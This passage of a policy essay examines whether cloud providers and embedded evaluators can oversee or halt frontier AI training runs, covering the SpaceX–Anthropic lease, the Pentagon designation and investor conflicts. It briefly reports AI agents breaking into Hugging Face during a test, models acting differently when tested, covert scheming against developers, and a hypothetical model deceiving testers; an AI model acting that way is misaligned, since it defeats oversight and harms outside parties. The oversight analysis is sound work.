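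A duty on data-centre owners to report their clusters, like the one in the 2023 order, would at least include the companies that customer checks leave out. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Reports from these five companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, whether they rented it out or used it themselves.

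### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access to a developer's models, records and staff much as an employee would. Early in 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, tried a limited version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and unpublished information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could go rogue. The pilot included two developers with their own data centres, so it did not depend on any cloud provider's cooperation.

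Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the evaluation group wants to go further. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, when the developer might already have been using it internally for months. Apollo Research cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before the final version that outside testers usually receive. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some risks depend on how the company monitors its agents.

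In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Depending on the assessment, evaluators can get access to source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible.

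Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model and records of its attempts at tasks. A cloud provider can hardly tell reinforcement learning apart from inference, so METR should learn things about the run that Microsoft or Oracle could not, even if one of them hosted it.

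But METR depends on OpenAI to identify the largest run. A compute record from OpenAI's suppliers could help provide a rough check on whether OpenAI has identified it correctly. The Apollo Research and METR assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, and neither is meant to list every training run or its FLOP.

OpenAI also has some control over what the evaluators publish. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for the evaluator's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. If an engineer mentioned an undeclared run and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo Research would need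 other evidence, such as a supplier's usage record, before it could publish the fact.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That comparison is fair for Goodfire but less so for METR, which sets its own priorities within the run OpenAI selected.

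Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the conditions under which embedded evaluations would fail: too little access, too few resources, or findings that have little influence on the developer's decisions. An evaluator at Google or xAI would matter more to compute oversight than one at OpenAI, because no outside cloud provider holds a second record of Google's or xAI's training runs. To fill that gap, the evaluator would need access to the software that assigns jobs to chips and permission to tell a regulator what it recorded. The auditors that the accord requires by December 31 may get much less than that.

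Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators. His proposals also include risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the pace of development (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He would let states go further in most areas, which would leave room for laws such as SB 53. Anthropic intends to admit evaluators whatever its competitors do, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). For now the evaluators are at OpenAI by agreement, and no law requires the company to replace Apollo Research's team when its four months end.

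## Can a provider stop a training run?

Apollo Research can warn OpenAI about a dangerous model, but it cannot switch anything off. The company that runs the data centre could disconnect a customer's chips from the network within minutes, which is why Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers the role of enforcer. Making a shutdown last is harder. The provider has to notice a problem, find grounds in law or in its contract, take the capacity away, and then defend itself against a customer that may be paying it billions of dollars.

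### From noticing a problem to defending the decision

A provider's records show how large a job is but very little about whether the resulting model is dangerous. They would be enough to enforce a rule about size, such as a ban on starting a run above 10²⁶ FLOP without telling the government. But a warning that a half-trained model had begun to deceive its testers would have to come from the developer, an evaluator or a government agency. Heim and colleagues allow for such outside warnings by keeping customer checks separate from decisions to cut customers off. A provider could then act on intelligence from law enforcement, and a violation that it found itself could lead to something milder than a shutdown.

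Standard contracts give a provider few grounds for stopping a training run. Amazon's acceptable-use policy prohibits illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, the promotion of violence or other serious harm, child sexual abuse material, attacks on computer systems and spam. Google and Microsoft prohibit much the same things. Training a very large model breaks none of these rules unless a law makes it illegal. A provider could cite the clause on serious harm, but it would have to argue that the model was already promoting harm before anyone outside the lab had used it.

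If a customer breaks the rules, the provider has a lot of discretion. Amazon's standard agreement lets it suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, if it determines that the customer is in breach or that the customer's activity threatens someone's security or could expose Amazon to liability. Ending the contract for a breach normally takes longer, because the customer has 30 days to fix it. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which may give the provider less discretion.

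Heim and colleagues suggest that providers write safety conditions for AI development into their terms of service. A provider could do this without waiting for legislation, but a developer with several offers can sign with a company that leaves the conditions out.

Public law adds little in the case of American labs. The November rule on remote access can force a foreign data centre to stop serving a Chinese developer, but it does not apply to domestic customers. The European Commission can make a developer restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but this power does not extend to the developer's cloud provider, and it concerns the sale of a model that already exists.

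Heim and colleagues list several measures a provider can take once it has grounds to act: refusing new capacity, slowing the customer's access, turning off one job, or cutting the customer off completely and reporting it to the authorities. They compare the milder options to a bank holding a payment while it asks questions. Turning off one job is usually better than closing the account, because the customer may also be using that account to serve millions of people who have nothing to do with the training run.

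A developer that loses access to a provider's chips can resume training elsewhere if it has a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained weights. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware fault sets them back hours instead of months. If the checkpoint is on the provider's storage, the provider has to decide whether the customer may download it. Amazon's standard agreement generally gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its data, and a ten-terabyte checkpoint would take a little over two hours to copy across a 10-gigabit connection. To stop the run altogether, the provider would also have to withhold the checkpoint, which is a much more aggressive step because the weights are the customer's property.

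Finally, a provider that stops a training run must be able to withstand a lawsuit. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another host.

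That precedent favours providers, but Parler was a small customer on standard terms and Amazon could point to specific posts. A frontier lab would have better lawyers and a better contract, and the provider might have only a suspicion. If Google suspended Anthropic wrongly, that might be a serious enough breach to free Anthropic from its minimum payments.

### Musk's condition on the Colossus lease

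Elon Musk has come closest to claiming this power over a frontier lab. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its Grok models. The site holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and supplies over 300 megawatts. Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed. He said SpaceX would rent computing power to AI companies that took the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity".

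It is unclear whether SpaceX has this right. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the formal announcement omitted the condition and that the contract might not include it. SpaceX later told staff at the US securities regulator that it did not have to file the agreements (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The only exit SpaceX described in its prospectus was a right for either side to leave on notice, for any reason. If the condition exists only as a post on X, a court would probably give it little weight, because commercial contracts usually exclude promises made outside the written text.

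Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and called the arrangement a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. That seems right, because the condition specifies no test, no required evidence and no way to appeal. It would also depend on what Anthropic's AI does, so it fits a model in use better than one still in training.

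The lease also gave Anthropic less security than the published payments suggested. SpaceX's prospectus listed payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion. On May 28 Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and said SpaceX had asked for the short lease. On those terms, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, SpaceX could count on at most $7.5 billion, or six months' rent, unless the lease was extended.

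The final prospectus of June 12 suggests how the two descriptions fit together. Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, which makes the minimum term about 180 days. SpaceX could therefore have had Colossus 1 back by early November 2026 without having to show any harm. Musk wrote that he might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce, though he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

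The terms in Anthropic's October prospectus have since given it more time. They raised the rent to about $3.1 billion a month from December, and neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. The 90-day notice period cannot start before those dates. A 90-day training run that began on December 5, 2026 would end in early March, about a month before SpaceX could take back any chips by ordinary notice.

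Even when a provider can give notice, the notice period is far too long to stop a run. At the rate Heim and colleagues assume, the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 25 days, and possibly less because some of them are newer and faster than the H100. Anthropic could finish three such runs there between receiving notice and leaving. To act as an enforcer, a provider therefore needs the right to suspend service immediately. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has disclosed whether their contract includes that right.

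Reclaiming the machines might not affect a training run. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that most of the capacity would go to inference for Claude's subscribers. Losing it would first mean slower service or tighter usage limits, and Anthropic would then have to decide how to divide its remaining chips between customers and research. That decision would be hardest in the first half of 2027 because, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, SpaceX can give notice well before much of the replacement capacity arrives.

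Musk has since played down the threat. In July, when a user on X suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its computing power, he replied that he would never do so "in a way that hurt them badly" (Miami Herald). In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, he wrote that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026). Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue between July and September (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026), so SpaceX would lose a great deal by cutting it off.

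Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed in May, estimated an 80 percent chance that the deal would survive two years. He thought the wording of the clause mattered less than the person in charge of it, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months before renting it a supercomputer.

### A safety board that Microsoft went around

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more formal arrangement, a joint safety board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them to the public. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval, according to the journalist Keach Hagey in her book *The Optimist* (2025). OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had given the New York Times a similar account in 2024, which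 Microsoft at first disputed.

The board reviewed releases, so it would not have stopped a training run even if everyone had followed the rules. The episode is still relevant to whether a provider can act as enforcer, because the company that reportedly skipped the check also owned the machines. OpenAI could complain, but it could not shut them down itself. Any scheme that relies on the provider to stop a dangerous model needs to address cases where the provider itself is rushing.

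### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft went through all the steps of enforcement against a military customer in 2025. On August 6, the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no breach of its terms. After the report, it hired a law firm to conduct a second review.

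The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, including accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. They found support for parts of the story, such as the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited the company's standard terms, which prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians.

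So a provider can enforce its terms against a powerful customer, and can find enough evidence without reading the customer's data. But journalists' reporting prompted the process, which took 50 days. By then the customer had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre, and the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. A training run is harder to move than an archive of phone calls, but 50 days is more than half of the 90-day run in Heim and colleagues' example.

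### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government came close to cutting off the frontier developer Anthropic through its suppliers, over a dispute about military use rather than a dangerous training run. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for "any lawful purpose", a phrase that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

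When Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, first announced the measure on X, he said that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so under those terms Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power at once.

The designation the courts have examined is much narrower. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas describes a decision under a 2018 federal purchasing law to exclude Claude from the department's own supply chain. That decision affects a contractor that builds Claude into military work, but not obviously one that rents servers to Anthropic.

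Google and Amazon accordingly enlarged their deals with Anthropic in April, and SpaceX, one of the government's largest contractors, began renting computing power to it in May. Forlini still lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as Anthropic's sources of computing power in October. No cloud company is publicly known to have withdrawn machines because of the designation. The designation may have limited sales of Claude to military customers through those clouds, but it did not extend to Anthropic's training.

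In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

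Even with this narrow scope, a cloud company with billions of dollars in military contracts might drop a controversial developer before anyone ordered it to. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, argues that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain where they stand.

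### One refusal or several

The effect of a refusal depends mostly on where else the developer can go.

| How the developer gets its compute | Effect of one provider's refusal | What the developer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| One exclusive provider | The run halts | Negotiate, sue, or look for a new host |
| Several providers | The run pauses, then moves | Restart from a checkpoint on another supplier's chips |
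| Its own data centres | No cloud provider is in a position to refuse | Carry on |

OpenAI in 2022 is a clear example of a developer with a single exclusive provider, Microsoft. OpenAI's code ran on Azure, its contract did not let it rent computing elsewhere, and no other company had a comparable cluster available for it. If Microsoft had refused to host GPT-4's training, OpenAI would have needed to get out of the contract, find tens of thousands of unused accelerators and rebuild its systems on them, which would probably have taken months.

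In December 2026, Anthropic could recover from the same refusal much more easily. It expected to have about 5 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that year, and a 100-megawatt run needs 2 percent of that. If Amazon turned off a run on Trainium, Anthropic could reassign chips at Google from experiments or inference and restart from the last checkpoint. The delay might be a few days if both sites used the same chips, or a few weeks if engineers had to adapt the run to a different kind.

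A developer needs a checkpoint to continue a run with another provider, so where it keeps its checkpoints matters more than how many cloud contracts it has. A developer that keeps copies with two providers loses almost no progress when one of them refuses service. But if Amazon held the only copy of Anthropic's checkpoint and withheld it, Anthropic would have to start again, and Amazon would have stopped the run almost as completely as an exclusive provider could.

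The outcome is harder to predict when Anthropic trains on chips it leases in buildings run by partners. The partner could cut the power, but it may have no right to interfere with the work. Google and xAI train on machines owned by their own corporate groups, so a government or their own staff would have to persuade them to stop a run.

One provider's refusal could stop Anthropic only if its other suppliers also refused. They have little information to act on, because Amazon has no regular channel for telling Google that it has suspended a customer or why. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format so that developers cannot escape the rules by dividing their work among providers. That would help a regulator notice a run that had moved to another provider, but it would not by itself make that provider refuse the work.

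It would be legally dangerous for the providers to agree among themselves to refuse service. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors not to deal with a particular company as a possible group boycott, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all compete with Anthropic in AI. A joint refusal would look like four rivals shutting out a fifth, whatever their motives. Realistically, only a government could make all of them act at once, either with an order or with a law specifying when every provider must stop.

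### Who should hold the switch

An exclusive provider that can stop a reckless training run can also stop one because the customer is a competitor, has insulted the provider's owner or will not accept a price rise. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre currently controls how people apply AI. Buying from several suppliers is a developer's main protection against such abuse, but it weakens legitimate enforcement to the same degree.

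Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. A provider could also slow a rival on purpose without formally suspending its service, by delivering servers late and blaming a shortage. The rival would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate, and rules for formal suspensions would not cover it.

Governments can misuse the power on a larger scale because they can command every provider at once. Hegseth's first announcement would have penalised a developer for keeping restrictions on the use of its model. An official who can halt a training run to protect the public could also threaten to halt one until a lab drops its safety rules. This risk is a strong argument against giving anyone, public or private, general discretion to cut off a lab whose work they consider harmful.

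One safeguard is to define the grounds for stopping a run in advance. A provider might have to suspend a run if the developer had not filed a required notice, or if a court or regulator had ordered it to. Both conditions are easy to check, unlike "harm to humanity," which a provider should not be the one to interpret. Sastry and colleagues, who argued for governing compute, also recommended limiting what such controls cover and giving procedural protections to the people they affect. They discussed hardware that would allow a risky run only after several parties had consented, much as the controls on some nuclear weapons require more than one person. Requiring several parties to consent makes it harder for one owner or minister to abuse the power to stop or allow a run, though any party could then block a harmless one.

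Notice and appeal are harder to arrange, because training runs are short compared with lawsuits. Under the law behind the Pentagon's designation, an agency normally has to tell the company what it proposes and give it 30 days to object, and the company can go to court afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond, and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The appeals court ruled 129 days after hearing arguments. In that time, a developer whose run had been stopped would have fallen a generation behind, while one allowed to continue during its appeal could have finished.

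A short pause would suit training better than a shutdown or a long notice period. The regulator would order the provider to stop the job, state its reasons in writing, and leave the checkpoint intact but locked. A judge or an independent panel would then have perhaps ten days to confirm the order or lift it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs. At that price, 60,000 GPUs cost roughly $690 million over 90 days, so a ten-day pause in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would waste about $77 million of rented chips if the developer had no other use for them. A government could afford to compensate a developer it had stopped by mistake, and having to pay would discourage careless orders.

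A cloud provider that obeys a regulator's order to stop a training run in good faith should not have to pay damages to its customer. American banks have similar protection when they report suspicious payments. The provider should still be liable if it acts without an order and turns out to be wrong, because otherwise it would have an easy way to hurt a competitor. If the developer uses several providers, the regulator would also have to send the order to all of them on the same day and require the developer to disclose where it keeps its checkpoints.

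## Providers that are also investors and rivals

If a regulator ordered Microsoft to halt an OpenAI training run, complying would hurt a company Microsoft partly owns. Amazon and Google would have the same problem with Anthropic. All three also build AI models that compete with the ones they host, so a setback for a partner could lower the value of their investment but also bring them customers.

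### Shares, loans and revenue

| Provider | Share of the developer | Cloud spending the developer has promised it | The provider's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27 percent of OpenAI | $250 billion | Phi and others |
| Amazon | 14.7 percent of Anthropic, or 23.8 percent if it converts all its notes | At least $110.0 billion | Titan and Nova |
| Google | 13.7 percent of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | Gemini |

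Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The cap weakens this financial tie a little, because if OpenAI would reach it well before 2030, delaying a model would only postpone Microsoft's payments, not reduce them.

Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes convertible into shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts the conversion price at about $2.09 a share for one year's notes and $5.05 for the other's, and reports that Amazon has converted only some of them. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so the remaining notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. The 23.8 percent figure is therefore the better measure of what Amazon has at stake. Rijo also reports that the contracts Anthropic filed cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent. Amazon already owns more than 12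 percent of Anthropic's shares, so the cap presumably applies to a narrower measure.

Google's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 15 percent, according to court documents described in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose funding as well as time if it paused training for long.

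EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and that a company controlled by Anthropic's founders was due to hold 50.1 percent of the voting power after the offering. Neither investor can outvote the founders on whether to train a model.

Other suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. Technopolis News lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC as buyers of $26 billion of its non-voting stock, so Microsoft now owns part of both OpenAI and one of OpenAI's main rivals. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom will also lend to Anthropic by accepting up to $42 billion of its notes in place of rent for leased chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if issued while Anthropic is in breach.

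### What the FTC's staff found

The FTC study of January 2025 describes the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships as they stood in September 2024. Much of the money the three providers invested came back to them, because the developers committed to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending". Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. One provider said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked.

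Exclusivity was one of several restrictions. At least one contract required the developer to keep its models on the investor's cloud at parity with its own service, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first. Several limited how the developer could share the benefits of the partnership with other cloud companies. At least one let the provider's executives advise the developer. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

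The providers also learned a lot about their partners' businesses. One received customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. With rights this broad, a provider could hardly claim not to know that its partner was preparing a major model. But it held those rights for its own business purposes, which gave it no reason to pass anything on to a government.

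The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and economic growth. Ferguson became the agency's chair a few days later. The study is good evidence of what the contracts contained but gives little indication of what the agency would do about them.

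### The British merger decisions

The CMA examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is "material influence" over a company's commercial policy, the next is de facto control, or the ability to decide that policy, and the highest is legal control. When the CMA examined the Anthropic deals, it could act only if Anthropic had more than £70 million of UK turnover, or if the two partners together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK.

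According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA did not decide whether this and Amazon's other rights gave it material influence, because the partners met neither of the size tests. Anthropic would almost certainly meet a turnover test today, since it earned $16.3 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026. The CMA could probably review a new increase in Amazon's control, but it is too late to review the 2023 deal.

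Google had similar consultation rights, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no seat on the board, and other investors had the same or similar rights. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA focused on the fact that Anthropic's agreements with Google for computing power and distribution were not exclusive.

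Google's consultation rights were in a side letter the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's deal. A month later Article 19 (2024), a free-expression group, argued in a civil-society submission to the CMA that large technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". The side letter shows that such terms can stay unknown to a regulator for 18 months, but it does not prove an intention to avoid scrutiny, and Google may have had no duty to disclose it.

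The CMA came closest to finding jurisdiction in its March 2025 decision on Microsoft. It found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had held some influence since 2019, but the deadline for reviewing that had passed, so the CMA had no jurisdiction. It stressed that the decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

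The companies' accounts changed during the inquiry. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, then later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The CMA got much of the remaining information from internal documents, which it had the power to demand. In one case from 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A compute regulator that relies on what partners say about each other should expect similarly incomplete and changing accounts.

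### What a 1 percent fall costs

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, Microsoft's 27 percent stake would be worth $270 billion, and a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft $2.7 billion. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were together worth over $300 billion at the offering price (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), so a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost them about $3 billion in total.

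These changes can quickly affect a provider's profits. Nolan reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings. Bad news about Anthropic could reduce Amazon's profits in the same way.

The proposed penalties for cloud providers are smaller. California's SB 1047 would have fined the operator of a computing cluster up to $50,000 for a first violation, about one fifty-thousandth of $2.7 billion, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. The customer-check rule that BIS proposed in 2024 carried much higher civil penalties, up to twice the value of the transaction. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $690 million at the price Anthropic first paid SpaceX, so the fine could reach $1.38 billion, about what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI's value fell by half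 a percent. The BIS rule would not have covered OpenAI, however, because it is an American company.

A provider would also consider its chances of getting caught. If Microsoft found a serious problem with a run, and thought there was a one in ten chance that reporting it would lead to a halt that took 10 percent off OpenAI's value, the expected cost of reporting would be 1 percent of the stake's value, or $2.7 billion. If officials had an even chance of discovering its silence, a fine of $1.38 billion would cost it $690 million on average, about a quarter as much. To make the two equal, the fine would have to be $5.4 billion, nearly eight times the rental price.

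This calculation probably overstates the temptation to stay silent. A routine notice that a run has begun should not affect OpenAI's value, especially if the government keeps it confidential. Employees who deliberately broke the BIS rule would have risked prison. If a cover-up came to light, Microsoft could also lose government contracts and customers in its other businesses, which earned it more than $100 billion of profit in its 2025 financial year. The temptation matters most when a provider has discovered something that could stop a run.

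A provider would still have this incentive if it sold its shares. If a fifth of OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment were profit, losing the contract would cost Microsoft $50 billion, about what it would lose on its stake if OpenAI's value fell by 18 or 19 percent. One provider in the FTC study was less worried about this risk, saying it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner could not pay. That would work well while chips are scarce, but not if demand for them fell.

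### How well banks report their own customers

Banks also have to report paying customers. An American bank that suspects a crime must generally file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury within 30 days of detecting it. The bank may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

Banks filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, but it is harder to say how useful they are. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, studied 19 banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 percent of their reports. But investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so that figure understates their use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and found in 2020 that more than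 72 percent had used banks' reports in investigations.

Some banks still monitor transactions badly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, the largest penalty ever under the main American law against money laundering. Between 2018 and 2024, its automated monitoring did not cover $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92 percent of its total volume, while executives held down compliance spending. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. TD had no stake in the criminals' businesses and neglected monitoring to save money. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would lose about as much as TD's penalty if OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and its value fell by 1.1 percent.

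JPMorgan Chase's dealings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff are a closer parallel, because the bank had money in funds that invested with him. Its staff in London investigated Madoff to protect that investment. In October 2008 they told the British authorities that his returns seemed too good to be true, and the bank withdrew about $275 million. It had not filed a report in the United States when the FBI arrested Madoff two months later. In 2014 the bank agreed to pay $1.7 billion over its failures.

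Reporting should be easier for cloud providers than for banks in some ways. Providers would watch a few dozen large customers instead of millions, so an official could read every report. But a bank can usually close a suspicious account without noticing the loss of income, whereas Amazon would notice if it lost Anthropic's business.

### What an owner knows, and what it might hide

The best argument for letting cloud providers own shares in AI developers is that investors learn more about the developers' work. Under a normal cloud contract, a provider sees little beyond how much computing the customer uses, whereas an investor with consultation rights, embedded engineers and regular financial reports can learn what a model is for and when the developer plans to release it. These rights don't guarantee early notice of major decisions, though. The CMA found that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest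 investor and its exclusive cloud provider at the time, had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

A provider that owns part of an AI developer also has a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose Microsoft believed that OpenAI's next model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that would halve OpenAI's value. The expected loss on a $270 billion stake would be $1.35 billion, so Microsoft would gain by spending less than that to remove the risk. A provider without shares would have much less reason to do so. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and a dangerous model could do far more harm than that to other people.

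As an investor in OpenAI, Microsoft shares the public's interest in preventing accidents. But after a near miss that nobody outside has noticed, disclosure would lower the value of its stake, which would encourage Microsoft to keep the problem quiet. Heim and colleagues' worry about false reporting by close partners applies mainly after such an incident.

Rivalry can instead give a provider a reason to exaggerate concerns about a developer's models. Google would have some reason to do this with Claude. It loses 13.7 cents for every dollar Anthropic loses in value, but it would come out ahead if Anthropic's customers moved to Gemini and it gained more than 13.7 cents for each of those dollars. Anthropic must also pay Google a minimum whether or not it uses the machines, so a damaging report would put little of that income at risk. Amazon has much less reason to exaggerate because its own models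 are weaker and its stake in Anthropic is larger.

These motives might balance out on average, but a regulator handling a single report could not tell from that report alone whether Google was protecting an investment or hurting a competitor. The FTC study shows that developers notice the problem, as one provider wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it.

### Competition policy and oversight

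Competition authorities generally want developers to be able to change suppliers. FTC staff say exclusivity terms and spending commitments could lock developers in. The CMA gave particular weight to the loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2025, and in the Google case, the absence of exclusivity helped persuade it that there was no material influence. Any provider that wants to avoid a British merger inquiry therefore has a reason to prefer a non-exclusive contract.

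Each new supplier makes it harder to count the FLOP in a training run, because Microsoft then holds less of the record.

Separate terms for training and sales remove part of the conflict. The CMA's main fear was that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models. This is a concern about distribution, and it matters to cloud companies that want to sell the models and software companies that want to build on them. A developer could train with one provider and sell through all of them, which would suit an overseer and answer most of this objection. Tying up the training of a developer as large as OpenAI would still make it harder for new providers to grow, because such a developer is an important customer for anyone who rents out AI chips. The FTC staff also raise the concern that a provider might withhold scarce machines from developers in which it has no stake.

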